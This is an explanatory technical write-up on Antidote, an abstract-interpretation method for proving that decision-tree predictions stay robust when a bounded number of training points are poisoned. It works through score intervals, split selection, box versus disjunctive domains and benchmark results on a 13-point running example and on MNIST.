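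The lower end depends on which points are missing. For a fixed number of deletions on one side, w + b is fixed, so the contribution is lowest when the product wb is. That happens when the two counts are as unequal as possible, which means taking the points from the smaller class. On the passing side of x ≤ 10, deleting one black point lowers the contribution from 3.11 to 1.75, and deleting the other lowers it to 0. The table below compares the resulting ranges for x ≤ 10 with the ones from interval arithmetic:

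| Budget | Interval arithmetic | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1.50, 3.94] | [1.75, 3.11] |
| 2 | [0, 5.14] | [0, 3.11] |
| 3 | [0, 6.00] | [0, 3.11] |
| 4 | [0, 15.20] | [0, 3.11] |

The jump at a budget of 4 occurs because all four points on the failing side could now be missing, and an empty set has no class proportions. In this case, Drews and colleagues assign every class the interval [0, 1]. Each of the two impurity terms also becomes [0, 1], so their sum is [0, 2], although the Gini impurity with two classes never exceeds 1/2. Multiplying this by the size interval [0, 4] gives [0, 8], so a side with only black points can contribute up to 8.

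### More than two classes

The upper end works the same way with any number of classes. Let a side have N points, with cᵢ in class i and shares pᵢ = cᵢ/N. Then

size × Gini = N − (Σ cᵢ²) / N.

If we treat the counts as real numbers, the rate at which this changes as class j grows is

1 − 2pⱼ + Σ pᵢ² = (1 − pⱼ)² + Σ pᵢ², where the sum on the right leaves out class j.

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. Removing a point from any class therefore lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, and T again gives the highest score.

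A more general argument also covers other impurity measures. Cicalese and Laber (2018), in *Approximation Algorithms for Clustering via Weighted Impurity Measures*, use a known property called superadditivity, which means that when a group is divided in two, the size-weighted impurities of the parts add up to no more than that of the whole. If an attacker contributed one part, that part's weighted impurity is at least 0, so the weighted impurity of the remaining points cannot exceed that of the whole set. The property holds for any measure that sums a strictly concave function of the class shares, provided the function is 0 at shares of 0 and 1. Entropy, which ID3 uses in place of Gini impurity, is one such measure.

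The argument requires concavity. *Asymmetric Impurity Functions, Class Weighting, and Optimal Splits for Binary Classification Trees* (2019) proves that, for two classes, splitting a group never raises the total impurity if and only if the impurity function is concave. For a learner with a non-concave function, the upper end would need a different proof.

Superadditivity also gives a quick check on any computed interval. The whole 13-point set has a size-weighted impurity of 2 × 7 × 6 / 13, or 6.46, so no test can score higher than that on any candidate training set. The upper bound of 8.97 that interval arithmetic gives for x ≤ 4 is therefore higher than any test can score.

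### What exact bounds would cost

With two classes, computing the exact range of a test's score takes only a few operations. The upper end is the ordinary score. For the lower end, it is best to concentrate the n deletions on one side, because each successive deletion from that side's smaller class lowers the score by more than the last. Of the two black points above, for example, removing the first lowers the score by 1.36 and removing the second lowers it by 1.75. We therefore remove as many points as possible from the smaller class on the passing side, take any remaining deletions from the smaller class on the failing side, and compute the score. We then repeat the calculation with the sides reversed, and the lower of the two results is the exact minimum. The calculation needs only the four class counts, which interval arithmetic also uses.

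With more classes, the best deletions on each side come from that side's smallest class, then the next smallest, and so on. Trying all n + 1 ways of dividing the budget between the sides finds the minimum. For 784 yes-or-no tests and a budget of 64, this means about 51,000 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Real-valued features would be harder to handle because Antidote groups neighbouring thresholds into one symbolic test, which makes it uncertain which side some points belong to.

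Exact bounds take much more computation for models that learn by gradient descent than for split scores, because each gradient update depends on all the earlier ones, while a split score depends only on how many points of each class are on each side. The mixed-integer programs that Sosnin and colleagues solve are NP-hard in general. Methods that need less computation bound the model's parameters after every training step, but they warn that these bounds can become too loose to prove anything.

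Meyer and colleagues suggest that future work could tighten the analysis with a more complex domain than intervals. For split scores, much of that improvement is possible with intervals if the transformer treats the whole score as one operation instead of combining separate intervals for class proportions, impurities and sizes.

Even an exact interval describes only one test. The learner compares all the tests on the same training set, but the deletions that give one test its lowest score may not be the ones that give another its highest, and separate intervals don't record this.

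## Deciding which splits the learner could choose

Different candidate training sets may have different best tests, so Antidote uses the score intervals to compute a set that must include every test the learner could choose on some candidate. Drews and colleagues store this set as a plain list, which loses no precision. If the list includes tests that the learner could not choose on any candidate, they come from the rule that decides which tests to include.

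### The cut-off

Write lb(φ) and ub(φ) for the lower and upper ends of the score interval of a test φ. Antidote first finds the lowest upper bound among all the tests,

u = min ub(φ),

and then keeps every test whose lower bound does not exceed it:

kept tests = {φ : lb(φ) ≤ u}.

Suppose three tests have score intervals [2, 4], [3, 7] and [5, 6]. The cut-off is 4. The test with the interval [5, 6] drops out because it always scores at least 5, while the test with [2, 4] never scores more than 4. The test with [3, 7] has to stay because it might score 3 on a training set where the first test scores 4.

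To see that the rule is sound, take any candidate training set T′ in Δn(T). Let φ′ be the test that the learner chooses on T′, and let φ* be the test whose upper bound is the cut-off. Then

lb(φ′) ≤ score(T′, φ′) ≤ score(T′, φ*) ≤ ub(φ*) = u.

The first and last inequalities hold because each interval contains the test's true score on every candidate. The middle one holds because the learner picks a test with the lowest score, so φ′ cannot score higher than φ* on T′. The lower bound of φ′ is therefore at most u, so the rule keeps φ′. Meyer and colleagues give essentially this proof for Antidote-P, which has the same cut-off. The argument works for any split score with sound intervals, not just Gini impurity.

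The proof also covers ties. If several tests have the lowest score on T′, the learner may choose any of them. The chain of inequalities holds whichever one we call φ′, so the rule keeps all of them. The rule uses ≤ rather than < because a tied test can have a lower bound exactly equal to the cut-off. A program that uses floating-point numbers should round lower bounds down and the cut-off up, because otherwise a rounding error could discard such a test and make the proof unsound.

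No rule that uses only the intervals could safely discard more tests. For any test that survives, the intervals allow a case in which it scores its lower bound and every other test scores its upper bound. None of those upper bounds is below u, so the surviving test would be a best split. Shortening the list requires either narrower intervals or a way to compare tests on the same training set.

### Splits that leave one side empty

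The learner ignores trivial tests, which put all the points on one side. Removing points can make a test trivial. In the 13-point set, x ≤ 0 separates the point at 0 from the other twelve. If the attacker added that point, the test is trivial on the clean training set, and the learner could not have chosen it there.

Drews and colleagues handle this with two groups of tests. A universal test is non-trivial on every candidate training set, which means each side of the split has more than n points of T. An existential test is non-trivial on at least one candidate, which means each side has at least one point of T. Every universal test is also existential. With a budget of 1, all twelve tests in the running example are existential, and all except x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 13 are universal.

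Antidote computes the cut-off from the universal tests only. The soundness proof compares the learner's choice with φ*, which assumes that the learner could have chosen φ* on T′. If φ* were trivial on T′, it might score lower than any test the learner is allowed to use. The cut-off could then be too low and exclude the learner's real choice.

However, Antidote has to compare all the existential tests with the cut-off, because the learner may choose a test on some candidates even if it is trivial on others. For example, x ≤ 0 is not universal for any budget above 0, but it ties for the best split if the points at 12, 13 and 14 are missing. An analysis with a budget of 3 that considered only universal tests would therefore miss a choice the learner could make.

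If there are no universal tests, there is no cut-off, so Antidote keeps every existential test. It also adds a "no split" outcome, written ⋄, for candidates on which every test is trivial. On those candidates, the learner stops and assigns a label from the points it has. For example, if a training set has a white point at 0 and a black point at 1, and the budget is 1, deleting either point leaves a single point that no test can divide. If a universal test exists, ⋄ is impossible because that test divides every candidate.

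Adding ⋄ is sometimes unnecessary. The most even splits of the 13-point set have six points on one side and seven on the other, so with a budget of 6 no test is universal. Antidote would therefore keep all twelve tests and add ⋄. But at least seven points would remain, all with different feature values, so some test could always divide them. The learner could run out of tests only if twelve points were missing.

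For Gini impurity, the restriction to universal tests is also stricter than soundness requires. Superadditivity, described earlier, means that splitting a group never raises its size-weighted impurity. A trivial test leaves the whole group on one side, so its score is at least as high as that of any other test. The middle inequality in the proof therefore holds even if φ* is trivial on T′, and the cut-off can safely come from any existential test. With a budget of 4, for example, x ≤ 10 is no longer universal, because all four points above 10 could be missing. If we use exact score ranges, the lowest upper bound among the universal tests is 4.60, from x ≤ 9. Including x ≤ 10 lowers the cut-off to 3.11. The analysis would still have to add ⋄ wherever the learner could run out of tests.

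These cases are easy to overlook because Drews and colleagues left them out of their article in *Communications of the ACM* for clarity. Meyer and colleagues also state the rule without them, and their simplified learner may choose trivial tests. This makes little difference with Gini impurity, since the learner can choose a trivial test only if no other test has a lower score.

### Real-valued features

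The rule so far assumes a fixed list of tests. This is realistic for yes-or-no features, such as whether a pixel is black, but learners usually derive thresholds for real-valued features from the training data. They sort the values and place a threshold midway between each pair of neighbours. In the 13-point set, the neighbours 4 and 7 give the test x ≤ 5.5. If the point at 4 is missing, 3 and 7 become neighbours and give x ≤ 5. If the point at 7 is missing, 4 and 8 give x ≤ 6. A tree trained on the clean data may therefore contain a threshold that the learner would not generate from the received data.

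Two values can become neighbours if at most n points lie between them. So each value can have up to n + 1 different next neighbours, which gives roughly (n + 1)|T| possible thresholds for one feature. In the running example, a budget of 1 raises the number of possible thresholds from 12 to 23. With 1,000 different values, a budget of 10 raises it from 999 to nearly 11,000.

Many of these thresholds divide the training points in the same way. Drews and colleagues group them into symbolic tests of the form x ≤ [a, b), which stand for every test x ≤ τ with a ≤ τ < b, where a and b are neighbouring values in T. The range excludes b because the point at b would pass the test x ≤ b but fails every other test in the group. For example, the thresholds 5, 5.5 and 6 all belong to x ≤ [4, 7). The 13-point set has twelve pairs of neighbouring values, so it needs only twelve symbolic tests for any budget.

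A symbolic test x ≤ [a, b) has three possible answers. A value of at most a passes, a value of at least b fails, and a value strictly between them gets "maybe". An input of 5.2 gets "maybe" from x ≤ [4, 7), and the analysis has to follow both sides of the split because 5.2 passes x ≤ 5.5 but fails x ≤ 5. The symbolic test can be too cautious. With a budget of 1, the input 5 passes at all three possible thresholds, but it still gets "maybe" because it lies between 4 and 7.

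Restricting an abstract training set to a symbolic test has to allow for undecided points too. The passing side contains at least the points with x ≤ a and at most those with x < b. A sound restriction joins the two possibilities:

⟨T, n⟩ restricted to x ≤ [a, b) = ⟨T, n⟩_{x ≤ a} ⊔ ⟨T, n⟩_{x < b}.

If a and b are neighbouring values in T, no training points lie strictly between them. The two sets are then identical, and the restriction and score interval are the same as for an ordinary test, so the only uncertainty is which side the input falls on. If some training points did lie between a and b, the join would raise the budget to cover the cases in which they end up on the other side.

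The selection rule stays sound with symbolic tests. Suppose the learner chooses the threshold τ on some candidate T′. This τ lies between the smallest and largest values in T, so it belongs to exactly one symbolic test x ≤ [a, b). Every threshold in that range divides T′ the same way, so the score of x ≤ τ lies in the symbolic test's score interval.

The proof also needs the learner to have had an available split that scores no higher than the cut-off. Let x ≤ [a*, b*) be the universal test that sets the cut-off. Since it is universal, T′ has points on both sides. The largest value in T′ that is at most a* and the smallest that is at least b* are neighbours, so the learner considers the threshold midway between them. That threshold may lie outside [a*, b*), but it splits T′ in the same way as a threshold inside, so its score is no higher than the cut-off. The learner's choice scores no higher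 than this threshold, so the rule keeps the symbolic test that contains the learner's choice.

Symbolic tests stop the number of tests from growing with the budget, but each different feature value still adds a test to check, even though Meyer and colleagues' tool combines tests that divide the data identically. They count 22,100 such values in Adult Income, a dataset for predicting people's earnings, and 53 in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending.

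### The running example with one suspect point

We run the analysis for the input 5 on the 13-point set, with a budget of 1 and a depth limit of 1. Every possible tree labels this input white. The table below compares the score intervals from the published transformers, using the optimal class shares, with the exact ranges. The last column gives the training points on the input's side of each split before any deletions.

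| Test | Published interval | Exact range | Points on the side of input 5 (white, black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | [4.36, 8.94] | [5.09, 5.83] | 7, 5 |
| x ≤ 1 | [4.00, 10.60] | [5.45, 6.45] | 6, 5 |
| x ≤ 2 | [3.56, 9.17], kept | [5.00, 6.33] | 5, 5 |
| x ≤ 3 | [3.00, 8.29], kept | [4.44, 5.94] | 4, 5 |
| x ≤ 4 | [3.57, 8.97], kept | [5.50, 6.40] | 4, 4 |
| x ≤ 7 | [3.20, 8.51], kept | [5.03, 6.10] | 4, 2 |
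| x ≤ 8 | [2.53, 7.73], kept | [4.33, 5.52] | 5, 2 |
| x ≤ 9 | [1.43, 6.42], kept | [3.00, 4.60], kept | 6, 2 |
| x ≤ 10 | [1.50, 3.94], kept | [1.75, 3.11], kept | 7, 2 |
| x ≤ 11 | [2.67, 5.19], kept | [3.11, 4.20], kept | 7, 3 |
| x ≤ 12 | [3.60, 6.16], kept | [4.20, 5.09] | 7, 4 |
| x ≤ 13 | [4.36, 8.94] | [5.09, 5.83] | 7, 5 |

With the published intervals, x ≤ 10 sets the cut-off at 3.94, and nine of the twelve tests remain possible choices, including x ≤ 3, whose lower bound is 3.00. The input 5 fails this test and falls on the side with four white points and five black ones, where the majority label is black even if no points are missing. The analysis therefore cannot rule out a black label, so the proof fails. The tests x ≤ 2 and x ≤ 4 would also make it fail, because they put the input on sides with equal numbers of white and black points.

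Drews and colleagues introduce their method with this input and a budget of 2. By this calculation, the transformers they later define cannot prove the prediction robust even for a budget of 1. A larger budget only widens the intervals, so x ≤ 3 also stays among the candidate splits for a budget of 2.

With exact ranges, the cut-off falls to 3.11 and only the splits x ≤ 9, x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11 remain. The input 5 satisfies all three. After one deletion, the smallest possible white share on its side is 5/7 for x ≤ 9, 6/8 for x ≤ 10 and 6/9 for x ≤ 11. White is still the majority in every case, so the proof succeeds.

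The learner could choose any of these three tests. If the point at 10 is missing, x ≤ 9 and x ≤ 10 divide the remaining points identically and tie for the best split. The same happens to x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11 if the point at 11 is missing. In that case x ≤ 11 scores exactly 28/9, the cut-off, so a rule that used < instead of ≤ would wrongly discard it.

For this example, it is enough to make a smaller repair that computes the true range of each impurity term p(1 − p) and leaves the rest of the interval arithmetic unchanged. The upper bound for x ≤ 10 then falls to 3.38 and the lower bound for x ≤ 3 rises to 3.75, which rules out x ≤ 3. The tests x ≤ 2 and x ≤ 4 are also ruled out. The remaining splits are the three that survive the exact calculation and x ≤ 8, which also puts the input on a mostly white side. The proof then succeeds as long as the analysis examines these four splits separately.

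Exact ranges are also enough for a budget of 2 if the analysis keeps the cases separate. The splits that remain possible are x ≤ 8 to x ≤ 12, and the input 5 satisfies all of them. White's narrowest majority is for x ≤ 12, where two deletions could leave five white points and four black ones.

For a budget of 3, the learner still labels the input 5 white on every candidate training set, but exact score ranges are no longer enough to prove it. The lower bound for x ≤ 3 falls to 2.86, below the cut-off of 3.11, so the analysis keeps it as a possible split. The split scores 2.86 only if the point at 0 and two of the white points from 7 to 10 are missing, and on such a training set x ≤ 10 is better, with a score of 1.67. x ≤ 10 beats x ≤ 3 on every candidate training set, but the analysis cannot rule out x ≤ 3 because it computes each split's range separately and the two ranges overlap.

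Comparing the two tests on the same training set would eliminate x ≤ 3 but would not complete the proof, because x ≤ 0 can tie for the best split. The tie happens only if three of the four points above 10 are missing, which leaves seven white points and two black ones on the input's side of that split. The abstract training set for that side has seven white points, five black points and a budget of 3, and it does not record which deletions led the learner to choose x ≤ 0. It therefore also covers a set with four white points and all five black ones, which would give the input a black label.

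## Following one input down the tree

After Antidote lists the splits the learner could choose, it must determine which training points could share a leaf with the input. Drews and colleagues simplify this task by analysing a learner that builds only the path the input takes through the tree.

### Building one path instead of a tree

The trace of an input is the sequence of tests that it meets between the root and a leaf. The trace-based learner takes a training set T, an input x and a depth limit d, and works as follows:

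1. If all the points in T have the same label, stop.
2. Choose the non-trivial test φ with the lowest split score on T. If every test is trivial, stop.
3. If x passes φ, replace T with T_φ. If x fails it, replace T with T_¬φ.
4. Return to step 1, unless the learner has already made d splits.

When it stops, the learner returns the most common label in T.

With a depth limit of 2, for example, the input 5 passes x ≤ 10 and then fails x ≤ 0. This leaves eight points, seven of them white, and the learner returns white.

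The full tree would give the same labels. A greedy learner chooses each test using only the points that have reached that node, so the other branches don't affect the trace. Some tree learners don't have this property. If a learner limits the total number of leaves, for example, a good split on one branch can prevent a split on another.

Without this shortcut, Antidote would need an abstract object that represents many trees at once, with different tests and shapes. Drews and colleagues call this a nontrivial problem in program analysis. With the trace-based learner, Antidote only has to represent the training points that have followed the same path as the input. It doesn't need to record the tests, because the final label depends only on which points are left.

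The drawback is that each input needs a separate run. But the split scores at the root don't depend on the input, so a program that certifies many predictions for the same T and n could compute the first list of possible splits once.

### Running the loop on an abstract training set

Antidote starts with ⟨T, n⟩ and runs the same loop with abstract transformers. The ordinary learner either stops at a given step or continues. The abstract version may have to do both, because the learner could stop on some candidate training sets and continue on others. It therefore sets aside the results for candidates on which the learner could stop, and carries on with the rest:

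1. Set aside the candidates that have only one label, if there are any.
2. Compute the possible splits. If they include ⋄, the "no split" outcome, set aside the current abstract training set too.
3. For every possible split, restrict the abstract training set to the side that x falls on.
4. Repeat up to d times. The possible final training sets are those still in play and those set aside earlier.

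The first step requires a way to find the single-label candidates. Write Tᵢ for the points of T with label i. A candidate has only label i if every other point is missing, which takes |T \ Tᵢ| deletions. If this exceeds n, no such candidate exists. Otherwise, the single-label candidates are exactly those that the following pair represents:

⟨Tᵢ, n − |T \ Tᵢ|⟩.

Removing the points at 0 and 4 from the nine points at or below 10 leaves an all-white training set. This uses the whole budget of 2, so the resulting pair has seven white points and a budget of 0. An all-black set would take seven deletions, which is too many.

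If more than one label is possible, Drews and colleagues join the resulting pairs. With two classes, the join is always the same pair that went into the purity test, so the information from the test is lost. For example, suppose a group has three white and two black points, with a budget of 3. The all-white pair has three points and a budget of 1, and the all-black pair has two points and a budget of 0. Their join has all five points and a budget of 3 again.

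### Candidates that should have stopped

Ideally, Antidote would carry forward only the candidates with mixed labels, since the learner stops on those with a single label. A pair ⟨T, n⟩ cannot express this condition, so Drews and colleagues carry forward the whole pair, including the single-label candidates. This is sound because the pair still covers all the mixed candidates, but the extra candidates can make a proof fail.

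Suppose the budget is 1, the learner has split the 13 points at x ≤ 9, and a second split is allowed. The input 18 is now in a group with a white point at 10 and black points at 11, 12, 13 and 14. If the white point is missing, the learner stops and returns black. If it is present, the learner splits at x ≤ 10, which separates the two labels perfectly, and again returns black.

The analysis still includes the all-black candidate when it scores the second split. Every test scores 0 on that candidate, so x ≤ 13 has a lower bound of 0 and stays on the list. That test leaves the input with only the point at 14 and a budget of 1, so the set could be empty. For a possibly empty set, the published transformer gives every class a share of [0, 1], so the analysis cannot rule out white. With only the mixed candidates, x ≤ 13 would have dropped out, because it scores at least 1.33 and the cut-off is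 1.

A small change to the filtering step would make this proof succeed. The learner never chooses a test that leaves one side empty, so at least one point must remain with the input after a split. Antidote could therefore cap the budget at |T_φ| − 1 instead of |T_φ| when it follows a chosen split. The point at 14 would then have a budget of 0, so the label would certainly be black.

### Joining the fragments

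An ordinary learner filters its data with one test. Antidote has a set of possible tests, Ψ, and each may leave the input with different points. In the box domain, which is the basic version of the analysis, Antidote joins all of these fragments into one abstract training set:

filter(⟨T, n⟩, Ψ, x) = the join of ⟨T, n⟩_φ for every φ in Ψ that x passes, and ⟨T, n⟩_¬φ for every φ in Ψ that x fails.

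If x passes every test in Ψ, the second group is empty. Drews and colleagues write its contribution as ⟨∅, 0⟩ and treat it as having no effect on a join. A programmer has to handle this as a special case, because ⟨∅, 0⟩ as an ordinary pair stands for one empty training set, and the join formula would raise the budget high enough to allow every point to be deleted.

Drews and colleagues show how much precision a join can lose. They take the nine points at or below 10, a budget of 1 and an input of 4, and suppose for illustration that the possible splits are x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4. The input fails x ≤ 3, which leaves the points at 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. It passes x ≤ 4, which leaves the points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Only the point at 4 is in both fragments.

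The union of the fragments is the original set of nine points. Each fragment lacks four of them and may lack one more, so the budget rises from 1 to 5. The two fragments together represented 12 training sets, and their join represents 382. The analysis describes the input's training data less precisely after this split than before it.

The loss of precision carries over to the next level. With nine points and a budget of 5, every test has a side that could be empty, so Antidote has no cut-off and must keep every test that divides the nine points, along with the "no split" outcome.

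### Keeping the fragments apart

The disjunctive domain avoids these joins. Its abstract state is a list of abstract training sets, each with its own possible splits, and the join of two lists is a list with the items from both. Antidote applies every transformer to each item separately. In the example above, it would continue with two fragments of five points, each with a budget of 1.

If three splits are possible at every level, the list grows to 3 cases after one level, 9 after two and 81 after four. Drews and colleagues warn that the number of abstract training sets may grow exponentially as trees get larger. Meyer and colleagues, who use the disjunctive domain in Antidote-P, report that it needs a lot of memory for the same reason.

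The precision of the split scores therefore affects how much computation the analysis needs, as well as whether it succeeds. In the 13-point set with a budget of 1, exact scores left three possible splits at the root, and the published interval arithmetic left nine. If those numbers stayed the same at every level, a tree of depth 4 would produce 81 cases with exact scores and 6,561 with interval arithmetic.

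Some cases can be merged without losing precision because their abstract training sets are identical, so the list needs only one copy. If an input passes both x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 8, the same seven points remain whether the learner applies both tests or only the second. Applying two tests on different features also gives the same set in either order.

Even with separate cases, the score intervals lose precision, and Antidote still cannot compare two tests on the same candidate training set. It can therefore keep tests that the learner could never choose. Now each test it keeps adds a case, and a single bad case is enough to prevent a proof.

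Antidote also does not record which deletions would have led the learner to choose a split, the same loss of information that blocked the proof for a budget of 3. The analysis therefore in effect allows the attacker to use the same budget twice, first to change the split and then to change the label.

Keeping cases separate also does not stop the budget from becoming a larger share of the data at each level. Meyer and colleagues say this is why they can certify fewer predictions for deeper trees.

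### The final test

At the end of the loop, Antidote computes an interval for each class share in each final abstract training set. A class i dominates if its lower bound is above the upper bound of every other class:

lb(share of i) > ub(share of j) for every j ≠ i.

If the same class dominates in every final case, Antidote reports that the prediction is robust. The class must dominate strictly because the learner may break a tie either way.

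With the optimal class shares, this test reduces to counting. Suppose that a case has N points and a budget of n < N, with cᵢ points in class i. The lowest share of class i is (cᵢ − n)/(N − n), provided that cᵢ is at least n. The highest share of class j is cⱼ/(N − n), provided that this is at most 1. The denominators are the same, so class i dominates exactly when

cᵢ − cⱼ > n for every j ≠ i.

The leading class must be ahead of each rival by more than the deletion budget. This condition is both necessary and sufficient for the label to stay the same under every possible deletion, so the final test loses no precision for any number of classes. If a proof fails at this point, either the label really can change or the earlier steps included a training set that the learner could never have reached.

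### Why the result is sound

By the soundness theorem, if one class dominates in the final abstract training set, the prediction for x is robust for the budget n. In the disjunctive domain, the same class has to dominate in every disjunct.

Suppose the ordinary trace-based learner runs on an arbitrary candidate T′ in Δn(T), alongside the abstract learner. If S is the set of points the ordinary learner has left at any moment, the proof shows that some abstract training set covers S.

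This is true at the start, because S is T′ and ⟨T, n⟩ represents all of Δn(T). Suppose that it is true at the beginning of a later round, and that ⟨R, m⟩ is the pair that covers S. There are three possibilities:

- If S has only one label, the learner stops. The purity test has set aside a pair that covers S.
- If S has mixed labels but no test divides it, the learner also stops. The possible splits of ⟨R, m⟩ include ⋄, so Antidote has set aside ⟨R, m⟩, which covers S.
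- Otherwise, the learner chooses some test φ. The selection rule has kept φ, and the restriction of ⟨R, m⟩ to the input's side of φ covers the points that the learner keeps. If Antidote then joins this fragment with others, the join covers them too.

So an abstract training set still covers S at the end of the round, and the argument repeats until the learner stops. Some final abstract training set therefore covers the points the learner takes its label from. If a class dominates there, the learner must return that class. T′ could have been any candidate, so all candidates lead to the same label. The received set T is also a candidate, so this label is the original prediction.

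In abstract interpretation, loops often need special treatment because the analyst doesn't know how many times they will run. Here the depth limit caps the number of rounds, so Antidote can go through them one by one.

Meyer and colleagues build their soundness proof for Antidote-P from similar parts, with separate propositions for filtering, impurity, set size, split scores and the choice of split. They prove soundness for a one-level tree and apply the procedure recursively for deeper trees. Dividing the proof this way is convenient because a new kind of tampering requires new arguments only for the steps it affects.

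### The running example with two suspect points

The 13-point set with the input 5, a budget of 2 and one level of splits shows the difference between the two domains. With exact score ranges, x ≤ 10 sets the cut-off at 3.11, and five splits remain possible:

| Possible split | Exact score range | Points with the input 5 (white, black) | White's lead | Closest result after two deletions (white, black) |
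|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 8 | [2.67, 5.52] | 5, 2 | 3 | 3, 2 |
| x ≤ 9 | [1.60, 4.60] | 6, 2 | 4 | 4, 2 |
| x ≤ 10 | [0, 3.11] | 7, 2 | 5 | 5, 2 |
| x ≤ 11 | [1.75, 4.20] | 7, 3 | 4 | 5, 3 |
| x ≤ 12 | [3.11, 5.09] | 7, 4 | 3 | 5, 4 |

The other seven tests drop out. The closest of them is x ≤ 7, with a lower bound of 3.43.

In the disjunctive domain, each row is a separate case with a budget of 2. White leads by at least 3 in every case, so it always dominates and the proof succeeds. The proof covers all 92 candidate training sets with five comparisons.

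The box domain joins the five fragments first. Each fragment contains the one before it and one more point, so the union is the largest of them, with seven white and four black points. The fragment for x ≤ 8 lacks four of these eleven points and may lack two more, which raises the budget to 6. White leads by only 3, so the proof fails: the joined pair includes a training set with one white and four black points, which belongs to none of the five fragments. The joined pair represents 1,486 training sets, compared with at most 235 for the five fragments together.

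For a budget of 1, the proof succeeds with the box domain. The possible splits are x ≤ 9, x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11, and their join has seven white and three black points with a budget of 3. White leads by 4, which is more than that budget.

Keeping cases separate does not remove the need for more precise scores, however. With the published interval arithmetic, the disjunctive domain would keep x ≤ 3 as a separate case, and the proof would fail because most of the points on the input's side of that split are black.

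### Merging only some of the cases

Antidote offers only two extremes, the box domain and the disjunctive domain. In their experiments, Drews and colleagues tried both and counted a prediction as proved if either succeeded. The disjunctive domain is at least as precise by construction, so the box domain can add a proof only when the disjunctive one runs out of time or memory. Drews and colleagues suggested that future work could look for a strategy between the two, which would keep many cases apart but join some to save time and memory. Meyer and colleagues kept the disjunctive domain for Antidote-P and describe no partial merging.

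The running example suggests that joining only some of the fragments could work. For a budget of 2, three cases are enough instead of five. Joining the fragments for x ≤ 8, x ≤ 9 and x ≤ 10 gives seven white and two black points with a budget of 4, which white's lead of 5 still exceeds. The fragments for x ≤ 11 and x ≤ 12 stay separate. Two cases would be too few, because any join that includes x ≤ 12 has a budget of at least 3, which is no less than white's lead, and joining the other four fragments gives a budget of 5 with a lead of only 4.

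Joining fragments at the last level would save little, because Antidote could check and discard each one as soon as it is computed. Joins would save more at earlier levels, where every case produces further cases below it, but an early join also raises the budget for all the splits that follow.

With an input of 8, a budget of 1 and two levels of splits, the first level leaves three fragments, for x ≤ 9, x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11. If Antidote keeps them separate, it has at most 24 second splits to consider, or 21 different fragments after removing duplicates. White leads by more than 1 in every fragment, so the prediction is robust.

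If Antidote joins all three fragments after the first level, the budget rises to 3 and the proof fails. The split x ≤ 7 is then possible and leaves the input with three white points and one black point, so three deletions could remove all the white points.

Joining only two fragments raises the budget to 2, and whether the proof succeeds depends on which fragments are joined. If Antidote joins the fragments for x ≤ 9 and x ≤ 10, white still dominates after every second split, and the proof succeeds with two cases at the first level instead of three. If it joins those for x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11, the split x ≤ 7 again leaves three white points and one black point. Two deletions could now produce a tie, so the proof fails.

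Both joins combine fragments that differ by one point, and both increase the budget by 1, but the first adds the white point at 10 and the second adds the black point at 11. A merging rule based only on the fragments' sizes and budgets would rank the two joins equally, so a good rule would probably have to use the labels too. For example, it could cap the number of cases and, whenever the list exceeded the cap, join the two whose union left the leading class furthest ahead of the new budget. This would stop the exponential growth, though an early join could still make a proof fail several levels later.

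## What Antidote proved on five datasets

Drews and colleagues ran Antidote on five standard datasets to measure how often the analysis succeeds on real data and how much computation it needs. They used the published interval arithmetic, so their results include the imprecision that made the proof fail for the input 5 in the running example. That example makes the method look weaker than it is on larger datasets. One suspect point is 7.7% of a 13-point training set, while 64 suspect points are 0.5% of a 13,007-point set, where the score intervals are much narrower relative to the scores.

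### Datasets and procedure

Iris describes flowers of three species by four measurements. Mammographic Masses and Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer describe tumors, which the tree labels benign or malignant. The other two datasets come from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Drews and colleagues kept only the ones and sevens, as earlier research on poisoning had done, and made two versions. In the real-valued version, each of the 784 pixels has a brightness from 0 to 255. In the binary version, a pixel is on if its brightness is at least 128 and off otherwise.

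For each dataset, they considered trees with one to four levels of splits:

| Dataset | Training points | Test inputs for proofs | Features | Accuracy at depth 1, 2, 3, 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 120 | 30 | 4 | 20.0, 90.0, 90.0, 90.0 |
| Mammographic Masses | 664 | 166 | 5 | 80.7, 83.1, 81.9, 80.7 |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 456 | 113 | 30 | 91.2, 92.0, 92.9, 94.7 |
| MNIST, binary | 13,007 | 100 | 784 | 95.7, 97.4, 97.8, 98.3 |
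| MNIST, real-valued | 13,007 | 100 | 784 | 95.6, 97.6, 98.3, 98.7 |

The first three datasets have no official test set, so Drews and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the points. For MNIST, which has 2,163 test images of ones and sevens, they measured accuracy on all the images but attempted proofs for only a random 100 to save time.

On every dataset except Iris, a one-level tree is within four percentage points of the best accuracy in its row. On Mammographic Masses, the four-level tree is no more accurate than the one-level tree. This matters because deeper trees are much harder to certify.

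For each dataset and depth, the search began with a poisoning budget of 1 and tried to certify every test input. It then repeatedly doubled the budget, retrying only the inputs that had succeeded so far. This loses little, since a prediction that is not robust for one budget cannot be robust for a larger one. When every remaining input failed, a binary search between the last two budgets looked for one at which some proofs still succeeded. For most inputs, the procedure finds the largest provable budget only to within a factor of two, so an image certified at 64 but not at 128 might have been certifiable at 100.

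A proof attempt failed if the analysis finished without a conclusion, ran out of the computer's 160 GB of memory, or took more than an hour. The certified rate therefore depends on the computer and the time limit as well as on the learner and the data. Drews and colleagues ran the procedure separately for the box domain, which joins all the cases after each split, and the disjunctive domain, which keeps them apart. They counted a prediction as proved if either domain succeeded, as if a user had run both at once.

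Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on ordinary datasets without attacking them, assuming that up to n of the points were malicious. The results show how many certificates a user could expect on similar data. Only the soundness proof supports the claim that Antidote never certifies a prediction that an attack within that limit has changed.

### Proofs for handwritten digits

In the main result, for two-level trees on the real-valued images, Antidote proved 38 of the 100 predictions robust for a budget of 64 training examples, or about 0.5% of the training set. With a sample of 100, the certified rate for all the test images could plausibly be between 29% and 48%.

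These 38 proofs took about 800 seconds each on average. Antidote uses a single processor thread, so at that rate it would take 20 days to go through all 2,163 test images.

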